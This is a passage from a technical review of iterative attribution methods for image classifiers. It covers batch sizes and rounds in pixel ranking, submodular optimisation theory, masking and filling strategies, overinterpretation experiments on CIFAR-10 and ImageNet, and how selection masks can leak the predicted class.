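PhaseWin's own guarantee rests on three other assumptions:

- The regions fall into q blocks of similar evidence. The first region from a block brings most of the gain, the blocks themselves have diminishing returns, and further regions from the same block add only small positive amounts.
- Pruning leaves at least one region from every block that isn't yet represented.
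- F stays between two linear functions of g, so a high value of F implies a reasonably high response.

Under these conditions, the first k regions reach a fixed share of the best possible F, minus a small loss for the extra regions within blocks. The share approaches 63% if the search nearly always picks the best region and rarely discards any. The proof also limits the number of phases to q + 1, one for each block and one for the leftover regions. For a fixed window, the total computation is then proportional to (q + 1)·n, which is linear in n if the number of blocks doesn't grow with n.

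However, the first assumption conflicts with the identity behind the impossibility proof. If a region shares its block with another, it adds a large gain when it enters an empty image, because its block is new. When it enters last, it can add only a small amount because its block is already represented. The identity requires these two gains to be equal, so no block can contain more than one region. This means q equals n, and the limit on computation is quadratic again. The gains also become nearly constant, which is close to the additive case that Gu and colleagues dismiss as degenerate.

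This doesn't affect the measured savings, but only experiments support them. The same is true of LiMA's savings, and none of the three methods has a guarantee that holds when regions interact in realistic ways.

### Refining the regions by responsibility

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, refine the partition during the search, whereas the previous three searches keep the one they start with. They begin with a few large regions and measure each one's responsibility for the classifier's label. A region is responsible if some set of other regions can be masked without changing the label, but masking this region as well changes it. If the smallest such set has k regions, the responsibility is 1/(1 + k), so a region that changes the label when masked alone scores 1. A region with no such set scores 0.

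In the four-region example, suppose the label stays the same as long as the confidence is at least 0.5. Masking region 1 changes the label only if region 2 is already masked, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Regions 3 and 4 have a responsibility of 0. Responsibility gives redundant regions equal, nonzero scores, whereas one-pass occlusion misses them and a greedy ranking scores them unequally.

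Testing every combination of many regions would be impossible, but four regions have only 16 combinations. The algorithm then splits the responsible regions into smaller ones and measures those, which concentrates the computation where the evidence is. It repeats the process from different random partitions and combines the results, so one badly placed boundary has less influence on the map. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original label.

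Chockler and colleagues found that their explanations were more accurate than those of existing tools when the object was partly hidden, and about as accurate when it was unobstructed. The method suits partly hidden objects well because the visible evidence is in separate places, and the method can keep dividing the regions that contain each part.

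## How batch size and number of rounds change the map

Unlike region searches, methods that rank single pixels choose a new batch in every round, so the user can vary the batch size k. An image of p pixels then takes R ≈ p/k rounds. The choice of k affects the amount of computation, how finely the pixels are ranked, and which interactions the scores can reflect.

### What a ranking costs

With one gradient per round, a full ranking takes R gradient calls. Integrated gradients with T steps take R·T. Exact rescoring runs the classifier once for every pixel that is still visible, so its total is

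p + (p − k) + (p − 2k) + … ≈ p²/(2k) + p/2

runs. For an image of 299×299 pixels, the three scoring rules compare as follows.

| Batch size k | Rounds, and gradient calls at one per round | Gradient calls with 20 integration steps | Classifier runs for exact rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89,401 | 1.8 million | 4.0 billion |
| 10 | 8,941 | 178,820 | 400 million |
| 100 | 895 | 17,900 | 40 million |
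| 1,000 | 90 | 1,800 | 4.0 million |
| 89,401 (one pass) | 1 | 20 | 89,401 |

The scoring rule affects the number of calls more than the batch size does. Gradient scoring with k = 1 needs about 45 times fewer calls than exact scoring with k = 1,000. The rounds must run one after another, so the number of rounds, R, also limits how fast a ranking can finish on any hardware.

### The error of a batch

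Let S be the set of visible pixels, f(S) the confidence with only those pixels visible, and ℓᵢ = f(S) − f(S∖i) the loss from removing pixel i alone. The loss from removing two pixels together is

f(S) − f(S∖{i, j}) = ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ + Iᵢⱼ,

where

Iᵢⱼ = f(S∖i) + f(S∖j) − f(S) − f(S∖{i, j}).

The last term, the interaction, equals the change in pixel i's loss once pixel j has been removed. Rescoring between the two removals would capture this change, but removing both pixels in one batch leaves it out.

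In the four-pixel example, f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄, exact scoring gives single losses of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, the first round removes pixels 1 and 2. The predicted loss is 0, but the interaction is 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.3. Sorting each batch by its scores gives the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2, which is the same as one-pass occlusion, so using two rounds instead of one gains nothing here. The insertion area is 0.625, compared with 0.9 for k = 1.

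Batching causes a similar error in forward selection. When the image is empty, adding either pixel 1 or pixel 2 gives a gain of 0.7, so a batch of two adds both. The predicted gain is 1.4, but the actual gain is 0.7. This does less damage than in backward elimination, because the redundant pixel only wastes a place in the ranking, whereas removing both copies destroys the evidence. The forward ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 has an insertion area of 0.825.

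Pixels that work only in combination have a negative interaction. With f = 0.9·m₁·m₂ + 0.1·m₃, removing either or both of the first two pixels lowers f by 0.9, so the sum of the single losses is twice the true loss from removing both. This error does little harm in backward elimination because it makes the pair look more important than it is, and the pair would stay until the end anyway.

For a batch of k pixels, the error is the sum of the interactions of all k(k − 1)/2 pairs in it. This sum is exact if we put the batch in any order and measure each pair's interaction after removing the pixels that come before both. A batch of 100 has 4,950 pairs. If the interactions have similar sizes and the same sign, doubling k roughly quadruples the error per batch and doubles the total over the whole ranking, since there are half as many batches.

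### Which pixels share a batch

Each pixel shares its batch with k − 1 of the other p − 1 pixels. The share of all pixel pairs that fall in the same batch is therefore

(k − 1)/(p − 1),

or 0.11% for k = 100 and p = 89,401. Rescoring has the chance to account for the other 99.89%, which sounds reassuring.

However, the loop fills each batch by sorting the pixels by score and taking the next k, so pixels with similar scores end up together. Interchangeable pixels have equal scores, so they tend to share a batch. Exact scoring makes this worse for redundant pixels, because each has a loss near zero while its copies are visible. They are therefore all among the first to be removed. Few pairs of pixels share a batch, but those that do include many of the pairs that most need rescoring.

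Neighbouring pixels are likely candidates because they often carry similar evidence, but how often they share a batch depends on the scoring rule. Ancona and colleagues observed that gradient-based maps vary much more from pixel to pixel than maps made by occluding patches. This noise would put some neighbours in different batches by chance. Nobody seems to have counted how often neighbours share a batch.

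A batch can also be deliberately made up of neighbouring pixels. Axiotis and colleagues built a version of Greedy PIG that, in each round, fixes the square patch with the highest total score and then recomputes the integrated gradients. They show example maps but no measurements.

With larger groups of copies, the result can depend on arithmetic unrelated to the image. In the earlier example, ten interchangeable pixels carry the 0.7, and two other pixels are worth 0.2 and 0.1. Exact backward elimination removes copies first, and the batch size determines whether one is left.

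| Batch size | Copies left after each round | Top two pixels | Confidence with those two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 7, … 1 | one copy and the 0.2 pixel | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | the 0.2 and 0.1 pixels | 0.3 |
| 3 | 7, 4, 1 | one copy and the 0.2 pixel | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6, 2 | the 0.2 and 0.1 pixels | 0.3 |

A batch size of 3 works but a batch size of 2 fails, because only 3 happens to leave a single copy, whose loss then jumps to 0.7. So reducing the batch size k may not steadily improve the map, even with exact scores. Only k = 1 always keeps one copy to the end.

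### Four effects of a larger batch

Comparing maps at two batch sizes mixes several effects. Three of them make the map worse, and two of those can be fixed with little computation and without changing k.

| Effect of a larger k | Size at k = 100, p = 89,401 | Remedy at the same k |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interactions | 4,950 pairs per batch | none |
| Coarser ranks | 895 distinct ranks | sort each batch by its scores |
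| Larger subsets | up to 99 unnecessary pixels | restore the last batch one pixel at a time |
| Lower computation | 895 gradient calls instead of 89,401 | not needed |

Restoring the last batch pixel by pixel takes at most k extra classifier runs. This step hardly matters at k = 100, because the average ImageNet subset had about 8,200 pixels. It would matter a lot at k = 5,000, because rounding up to a full batch could add 5.6% of the image.

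With both remedies, any remaining difference between the results for two batch sizes comes from missed interactions or arbitrary tie-breaking. Without them, a smaller k could give a smaller subset only because the rounding is finer.

### When a smaller batch doesn't help

A gradient gives only an estimate sᵢ of the loss ℓᵢ. The true loss from removing a batch B is then

Σ sᵢ + Σ (ℓᵢ − sᵢ) + the interactions within B.

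Setting k = 1 removes only the last term. It leaves ℓᵢ − sᵢ, the error in each pixel's score, as large as before.

An identity from Ancona and colleagues explains this error. For a zero baseline, a pixel's occlusion score equals its value times the average slope as that pixel alone goes from zero to its true value. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the true value, so it discarded the last copy in the ReLU version of the redundant pair even with k = 1.

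As k shrinks, the map approaches the one the gradient produces with k = 1, which can be far from the exact map. The best evidence that this happens in real networks is the edge-heavy subsets that Carter and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with k = 1.

Each gradient call also returns the current confidence, so after every removal the loop can compare the actual drop in confidence with the predicted drop without extra computation. At k = 1 there are no pairs of pixels within a batch, so any mismatch must come from the gradient. If the mismatches per pixel are about as large at k = 1 as at k = 100, smaller batches waste computation and the scoring rule needs changing.

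### How many rounds the theory asks for

Optimisation researchers have studied the value of extra rounds in a more abstract setting. In *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, Ene and Nguyễn (2018) define an algorithm's adaptivity as the number of rounds it needs when each round can make a number of parallel function evaluations that is at most polynomial in the number of elements. By this definition, one-pass occlusion takes one round, and exact greedy search for a set of K pixels takes K rounds.

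The central result comes from *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018), which considers picking at most K of n elements to maximise a function that is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, and monotone, meaning that adding an element never lowers it. According to *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018), Balkanski and Singer's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a third of the best possible value in a number of rounds proportional to log n. No algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value with substantially fewer rounds.

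Axiotis and colleagues cite this result to explain why they give integrated gradients several rounds. They say it shows that about log n/log log n rounds are necessary to do provably better than a one-shot method. The theorem only concerns guarantees on the hardest functions, and two rounds can beat one on an easier function. In the four-pixel example, Greedy PIG could fix only pixel 1 in its first round and rank the other three by their scores in the second. This gives the order 1, 3, 4, 2, in which the first k pixels are the best set of k pixels for every k.

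Later algorithms came closer to the 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best value that full greedy search guarantees. Ene and Nguyễn came within ε of that fraction, for any small ε, in a number of rounds proportional to ln n/ε². *Submodular Maximization with Nearly Optimal Approximation, Adaptivity and Query Complexity* (Fahrbach, Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam, 2018) gives the same guarantee with a number of rounds proportional to log n and, on average, a number of evaluations proportional to n. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) constructs problems on which any algorithm with r rounds falls short of the 63% by at least an amount proportional to 1/r. This result applies when r is below a third of log₂ n, which is about five rounds for 89,401 pixels.

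These results don't give a recommended R. For n = 89,401, ln n is about 11.4, or roughly a dozen rounds, while ln n/ε² is about 1,140 when ε = 0.1. Both figures leave out an unknown constant factor.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the theory applies to image classifiers. Pixels that work only in combination break submodularity. Confidence isn't monotone either, since the three CIFAR-10 networks that Carter and colleagues tested were on average slightly more confident on 5% of the pixels than on the whole image. The limit on set size also matters, because *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) shows that without it a fixed number of rounds is enough for any n. Some functions are also easier than the worst case. In *Approximation Guarantees for Adaptive Sampling* (2018), Balkanski and Singer raised the guarantee from a third to nearly a half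 under mild conditions on the function's curvature, and closer to 1 for functions that are more homogeneous in a sense they define.

The algorithms with these guarantees also don't just take the k highest scores in each round. That rule can do very badly even on a monotone submodular function. For example, suppose an image has 800 groups of 100 interchangeable pixels, where each group adds about 1/800 to the confidence once any one of its pixels is visible, and the groups differ very slightly in value. With k = 100, each round of forward selection adds all 100 pixels from a single group. After eight rounds it has added 800 pixels but covered only eight groups, for a confidence of about 0.01. One pixel from each group would have reached 1.0, and choosing just the first 100 pixels at random would have covered about 94 groups. Balkanski and Singer's method relies on random sampling, and this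 example suggests why sampling helps. The guarantees therefore don't apply to Greedy PIG or any other method that selects the top k pixels in each round, even when the assumptions about the function hold.

### Constant and shrinking batches

The batch size can change between rounds. In an early example of recursive feature elimination, Guyon and colleagues first cut their list of genes to a power of two and then dropped half of the remaining genes in each step. Large batches are riskier in attribution because the classifier isn't retrained, so it can't shift weight onto a remaining copy of a removed feature.

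If each round removes a fixed share q of the remaining pixels, the number of rounds grows with log p instead of p. Exact rescoring then takes fewer runs, about p/q in total, but the share of pixel pairs removed in the same batch rises to q/(2 − q). The following table applies several schedules to an image of 89,401 pixels.

| Schedule for backward elimination | Rounds | Pairs in the same batch | Runs for exact rescoring |
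|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels per round | 895 | 0.11% | 40 million |
| 895 pixels per round | 100 | 1.0% | 4.5 million |
| 10% of the remaining pixels | about 100 | 5.3% | 0.9 million |
| Half of the remaining pixels | about 17 | 33% | 0.2 million |
| 80 rounds of 1,000, then 12 per round | 864 | 1.0% | 7.7 million |

The argument for shrinking batches is that most pixels in a photograph probably don't matter, so the loop can discard those in large batches and use small batches for the important ones. The two-stage schedule in the last row switches to small batches at 9,401 pixels, just above the average subset size on ImageNet. It takes about as many rounds as a constant batch of 100.

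Redundancy is the argument against starting elimination with large batches, because exact scoring puts redundant pixels in the early batches. In the four-pixel example, removing three pixels and then one leaves pixel 3 until last and gives an insertion area of 0.625. Removing one and then three gives the order 2, 3, 4, 1 and an area of 0.9, as good as full exact elimination. Forward selection doesn't have this conflict because its important choices come first, so small batches that grow later suit it well.

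The 10% schedule would make exact scoring feasible on full-size photographs, for which exact elimination takes too much computation. It needs 0.9 million runs, only 1.7 times as many as exact elimination needs for one CIFAR-10 image, although each run on the larger image takes longer. Running gradient scoring with the same schedule on the same images would show how much of the border-heavy pattern on ImageNet comes from the gradient.

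The loop can also use the classifier's output to adjust the batch size. After removing a batch, it compares the actual loss with the sum of the predicted losses. If the gap is above a tolerance, it restores the batch and tries again with half the size. In the four-pixel example, the batch of pixels 1 and 2 has a predicted loss of 0 and an actual loss of 0.7, so the loop would reject it and remove pixel 1 alone. PhaseWin does something similar for regions, ending a phase when a recomputed gain has fallen too far. The check can miss errors because positive and negative ones within a batch can cancel, but it needs extra computation only when the loop rejects a batch.

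### What published comparisons show

There is little direct evidence on how batch size affects the map when the features are single pixels. Carter and colleagues used k = 100 on ImageNet and k = 1 for the gradient version on CIFAR-10, so they never compared two batch sizes on the same images. Axiotis and colleagues used 100 rounds for their image measurements but did not report the batch size. They treated the three colour values of each pixel as separate features, 150,528 in total, so if the 100 rounds covered the whole image, each round fixed about 1,500 values.

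Their comparison with ordinary integrated gradients tests two values, R = 1 and R = 100, with the same number of gradient calls. In one example, a photograph of a tabby cat, the top 15,000 values from 100 rounds gave a confidence of 0.9973, compared with 0.00003 for the single pass. On this kind of measure, 100 rounds clearly beat one, but it is unknown whether ten would have been enough or whether 1,000 would have been better still.

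The same paper varies T, the number of integration steps per round, but only on tabular advertising data. It uses Greedy PIG to select features, retrains a model on them and measures the model's error. With ten features, the loss was 0.4629 for one step and 0.4627 for five, and with 30 features it was 0.4508 and 0.4509. Integrated gradients had losses of 0.4641 with ten features and 0.4533 with 30. The extra steps made almost no difference, so on similar data the computation might be better used for more rounds. Extending this to images is a guess, because the gradient at a mostly blank input may be much less reliable.

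Region searches are a closer parallel, because dividing an image into more regions makes each fixed batch smaller. Gu and colleagues ran full greedy search with 50 and 100 regions to explain Grounding DINO's detections on three photo collections.

| Photographs | Regions requested | Model runs | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 50 | 2,549 | 0.5195 | 0.0375 |
| MS COCO | 100 | 10,100 | 0.5459 | 0.0375 |
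| RefCOCO | 50 | 2,291 | 0.7278 | 0.1240 |
| RefCOCO | 100 | 10,100 | 0.7419 | 0.1250 |
| LVIS, rare objects | 50 | 2,545 | 0.3411 | 0.0265 |
| LVIS, rare objects | 100 | 10,100 | 0.3695 | 0.0277 |

Four times the computation raised the insertion area by 2% to 8% and did not improve deletion. These gains are small, but two settings are too few to show where they stop. Changing the number of regions also moves their boundaries, so the settings differ in more than the interactions they miss. On bird photographs, smaller square patches had lowered the insertion area.

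*Attribution Mask* (2021) comes closest to systematically varying the number of rounds. Its method computes an attribution map, uses it to mask the image, and repeats both steps on the masked image. The score is a VGG16 network's accuracy on the masked CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy on the original images is 91.5%.

| Masking rounds | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Gradient times sign of input |
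|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% |

For two of the standard scores, a second round helped, but further rounds steadily undid the gain. The paper's own score kept improving, so the best number of rounds depends on the scoring rule. These results can't be used to choose R for the methods here, because more rounds mean more masking in the paper's procedure, whereas in backward elimination they mean finer steps through the same complete ranking. Accuracy with the masks was also higher than on the original images, which suggests that the masks did more than identify what the network had been using.

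Several other studies vary something called a step or an iteration, but not the number of pixels removed. *IG2* (2024) builds a path by gradient steps and reports that small steps give cleaner but incomplete maps, while large steps give complete but noisy ones. The number of steps hardly mattered once the optimisation had nearly converged. *FAME* (Feature Activation Map Explanation, not the formal method of the same name) produced very coarse maps after one iteration, and its maps settled between about 75 and 200 iterations. In SAMP, finer steps made the deletion area worse. These results give no reason to expect a pixel ranking to settle at any particular k.

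### Checking whether a map has stabilised

Without a published sweep, users have to test the batch size on their own images. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) contains a useful model for such a test, although it concerns integration steps. It compares attributions computed with 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps against a reference with 300, using the average absolute difference and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Absolute differences make little sense for rank maps, so a version for batches needs other measures:

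1. Keep the image, class, baseline and scoring rule fixed. Sort the pixels within each batch by score, and restore the last batch of a subset one pixel at a time.
2. Run the method several times at the same k, adding tiny random noise to the scores to break ties differently. The differences between these maps are the noise level.
3. Halve k repeatedly, for example from 800 to 400, 200 and 100. Each run costs about twice as much as the one before, so the whole series costs less than twice the final run when each round uses one gradient.
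4. Compare each map with the next by rank correlation, by the overlap of their top 1%, 5% and 10% of pixels, and by the size of the subset that reaches τ.
5. Compare the confidence with only the top pixels of each map visible.
6. Accept a batch size when two further halvings change these measures no more than the noise does.

Step 2 matters because tie-breaking alone can move the remaining pixels, as it did for one CIFAR-10 network. Step 4 measures overlap because rank correlation covers all pixels, and the unimportant majority can dominate it. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of their top 5% of pixels, so overlap needs to be far above that to suggest that the maps agree.

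Step 5 distinguishes two kinds of disagreement between maps. If the top pixels overlap little and one map's pixels give much lower confidence, that map's batch size is probably too large. If they overlap little but give the same confidence, the image probably contains several equivalent subsets of pixels, and k only determines which one the map shows. A smaller batch won't resolve this, so it is better to report several subsets than to pick one map.

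Halving the batch size twice is safer than halving it once because a map can look settled and then change again. *SAM* (2020) tracked a method that optimises a mask over 450 steps. For one photograph of a couch, the mask looked stable at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, stable at 379 and 409, and noisy again at 449. The ten-copy example shows that changing the batch size can cause similar reversals even when the scores are exact.

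A stable map can still be wrong. *SAM* also found that as SmoothGrad averaged over a larger number of noisy copies of an image, its maps for one network grew steadily more similar to the plain gradient maps of a different network. Gradient scoring could likewise produce a stable map that disagrees with the one from exact scoring. The remaining check is to run exact scoring on a few of the same images, either with a 10% schedule or on small versions if the classifier accepts them, and see whether the two maps agree by the same measures.

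## What replaces a removed pixel, and what tiny subsets prove

Rescoring more often makes a ranking follow the classifier's output more closely, but that output isn't always meaningful. By the time backward elimination has removed 95% of a photograph, the classifier's input is scattered coloured dots on a flat background. Its training data contained nothing like this, so its confidence there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images. Forward selection has the same problem in its first rounds.

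### Why a search makes the problem worse

One-pass occlusion and iterative search both run the classifier on altered images, but only iterative search builds on the results. Suppose the measured confidence for a candidate image is v + e, where v comes from the image content and e is an error caused by the unnatural gaps. BackSelect keeps the candidate with the largest sum, so among candidates with similar v it keeps the one with the largest e. If 1,000 candidates had independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the largest error would average about 3.2σ. The next round starts from the candidate BackSelect kept, so favourable errors can build up.

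The search also chooses from about 10⁸⁷ possible subsets of 51 pixels (5%) in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if a classifier responds sensibly to nearly all of them, a search guided by its output may end at one of the exceptions.

In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) relate such errors to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network give a confident wrong answer. Carter and colleagues reject the comparison for their subsets because an adversarial attack changes pixel values, while the pixels in a sufficient subset keep their original values. But the search replaces all the other pixels, using the classifier's output to choose which ones.

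Cutting CIFAR-10 images to 5% of their pixels raised the mean confidence in the predicted class by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. The increase could come from removing pixels that count against the class or from errors that happen to favour it, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Black, grey and other fillings

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how black filling affects a ResNet-50 by blacking out 16×16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When a random half of each image was black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, probably because scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword. Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black,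 most of the changed predictions had little to do with the photograph.

This bias also affects attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

Grey filling replaces removed pixels with the dataset mean, so it is the same as zero filling in normalised images, where black is a negative value. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) compares black and grey filling with layer masking, the paper's own method. The table gives the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as 16×16 patches are removed. Higher is better. "Salient" patches are those that separate importance maps mark as relevant to the class.

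| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Grey is somewhat better than black, but with both, removing random patches does more damage than removing the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches usually form one connected block, while random patches form a maze-like pattern. With layer masking, removing the salient patches does more damage, as it should. These tests used patches and larger segments, but pixel rankings also tend to leave scattered gaps, so a similar distortion could affect them.

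Blurring removes only fine detail, so it keeps the image closer to the training data. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a network can be robust to blur in a region and still rely heavily on that region. A blurred photograph also still shows colours and rough shapes, so the confidence may reach the threshold τ before FindSIS restores any pixel. The method then returns no subset, even though the classifier is using the photograph's content.

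Generative filling uses a second network to fill the gap with plausible content. The result can look natural, but the generator may put back the kind of feature the method removed, such as a dog's snout. In late rounds, nearly the whole picture comes from the generator, so the ranking reflects both the classifier and the generator. Balasubramanian and Feizi discuss blur and generative filling without measuring either. Jain and colleagues report similar conclusions for black and the other fillings they tried.

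*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces noisy linear imputation, which takes less computation and also makes gaps less obvious. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves a system of linear equations to fill all the gaps together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot filled pixels. The network made almost no mistakes when the pixels had a fixed value, and many more when they were filled by linear imputation.

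The method fills in each image once, to evaluate a finished attribution map. A search using it would have to solve a new system of equations for every candidate. The search would also lose some precision, because when only 5% of the pixels are left, each one determines the colour of its neighbourhood, so removing it would change many other pixels.

### Masking inside the network

Some networks can leave the removed parts of an image out of the computation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Jain and colleagues removed patches by dropping their tokens. The predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

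Tokens are too coarse for ranking individual pixels, since a 224×224 image has only 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They would suit a region search, where exact elimination over 196 patches takes 19,306 runs. Using a transformer without dropping tokens isn't enough. When Carter and colleagues ran Batched Gradient SIS on a transformer and masked pixels, the example subsets looked just as meaningless as those from other networks.

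Layer masking brings a similar idea to convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of numbers. It carries the mask through the network along with the image:

1. Before each convolution, clear the masked cells. Then fill those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat until the filled border is as wide as the convolution's window.
2. Apply the convolution.
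3. Mark an output cell as visible if at least one cell in its window was visible.
4. At the end, average the network's features over the visible cells only.

The padding in step 1, which avoids a sharp edge that would activate edge-detecting filters, accounts for much of the benefit. With zeros in the border instead, the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over several ways of dividing the image and ordering the removals, fell from 0.560 to 0.450, close to the 0.440 for grey. With the full method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy with half of its 16×16 patches missing at random.

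The method's advantage may be smaller when the visible pixels are scattered. ResNet-50's first convolution uses 7×7 windows. If a random 5% of the pixels remain, about 92% of these windows contain at least one of them, so step 3 marks nearly the whole image as visible. The network then processes mostly padding, and layer masking becomes a form of interpolation. Nobody seems to have tested layer masking on the inputs that late rounds of a pixel search produce.

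### How much of an image a classifier needs

The overinterpretation experiments replaced removed pixels with zeros, the simplest option. Carter and colleagues define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They kept the top 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, ranked by exact backward elimination. They tested the original networks and trained new ones from scratch on these subsets.

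| Network | Full images | Selected 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new networks | Random 5%, new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

The original networks scored only about 10% on random subsets, which is chance level for ten classes.

The search keeps the original network's confidence in its predicted class high, so its prediction on the selected subset usually matches its prediction on the full image, right or wrong. An accuracy of 94.76% on these subsets therefore mainly confirms that the search succeeded. The new networks' accuracy is more informative, because they learned from the true labels, which the search never used.

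People did far worse. Four volunteers classified 100 images at three levels of masking, and their average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is about 94%. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because the volunteers had no examples to learn from, while each new network trained on the whole training set of such subsets. But it does show that the subsets are not recognisable to people, as the definition of overinterpretation requires.

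For ImageNet, the subsets held 10% of the pixels and came from the gradient version of the search.

| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Full images | Full images | 77.21% | 93.53% |
| Inception v3 | Full images | Selected 10% | 73.87% | 83.43% |
| Inception v3 | Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.37% | 83.73% |
| Inception v3 | Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.53% | 85.36% |
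| ResNet50 | Full images | Full images | 76.13% | 92.86% |
| ResNet50 | Full images | Selected 10% | 45.14% | 64.12% |
| ResNet50 | Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 65.71% | 80.45% |
| ResNet50 | Random 10% | Random 10% | 55.70% | 79.06% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet50's selected 10% | ResNet50's selected 10% | 65.67% | 81.30% |

Random pixels did much better here. A new Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels came within 7 points of the one trained on selected pixels, and its top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among its five best guesses) was higher. Much of what a network can learn from 10% of an ImageNet photograph therefore doesn't depend on the search.

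Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels hold real evidence about the class. They argue that a new network could not learn from the subsets and then classify unseen test images unless the subsets contained a real statistical pattern, whereas high confidence on a nonsensical image could be mere overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random subsets of the same size are less accurate, and the selected subsets also work for other architectures. On this view, the fault lies in the benchmarks, which contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

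### Reading the class from the mask

The argument omits the trained classifier's role in choosing the pixels. Suppose a program kept the top-left pixel of every image it classified as a cat and the top-right pixel of every image it classified as a dog. A new network could learn to match the program's accuracy using only the position of the kept pixel, not its colour. Backward elimination isn't designed to encode the predicted class this way, but the positions it keeps may still differ from class to class.

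Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and z the filled image. I(z; C) is the mutual information between z and C, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. It sets limits on the accuracy that a network trained on z can reach. They show that

I(z; C) = I(z; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | z).

The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known, and it offsets the second to the extent that the filling hides the mask.

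If the filled image reveals the mask, the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Filling with exact zeros makes the mask easy to detect, because zero is the mean after normalisation and real pixels rarely equal the mean in all three colours. In the code with two corner pixels, the first term is also zero, so everything the new network learns comes from the mask.

The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods based on two gradient methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The highest accuracy for any method's masks was almost 80%, compared with 85% for their network on full images. These masks weren't made by backward elimination, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the overinterpretation experiments. Carter and colleagues don't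 report the same test on their own masks, which would be the most direct check.

The comparison with random subsets doesn't rule out leakage, because a selected mask may carry a lot of information about the class, while a random mask carries none. The gap between 94.96% and 51.27% may therefore reflect both better pixels and a more informative mask.

Networks that never trained on masked images can also respond to a mask's shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object in ImageNet photographs with a mask of exactly its shape. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which destroyed the shape without changing the size of the covered area. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with the intact and broken masks was much closer when the masks were black or grey than under layer masking. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like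 sunglasses. A sufficient subset of pixels is therefore sufficient only together with the pattern that fills the removed pixels.

### How the choice of pixels leaks the prediction

Hiding the mask would not remove every leak. For example, if every image contains red and blue pixels at random positions, and both colours are equally common in both classes, a program could keep a red pixel when it predicts "cat" and a blue one when it predicts "dog". The prediction could then be read from the kept pixel's colour, though not from its position. The identity's first term includes this leak as if it were ordinary evidence in the pixels.

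*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a definition that covers both cases. A selector has label leakage if knowing that it chose the features changes the probability of a class. For example, a red pixel leaves cat and dog equally likely until we learn that this program chose it, which tells us the class. Backward elimination very probably leaks in this sense, because anyone who knows the procedure knows that the subset keeps the confidence in the predicted class high.

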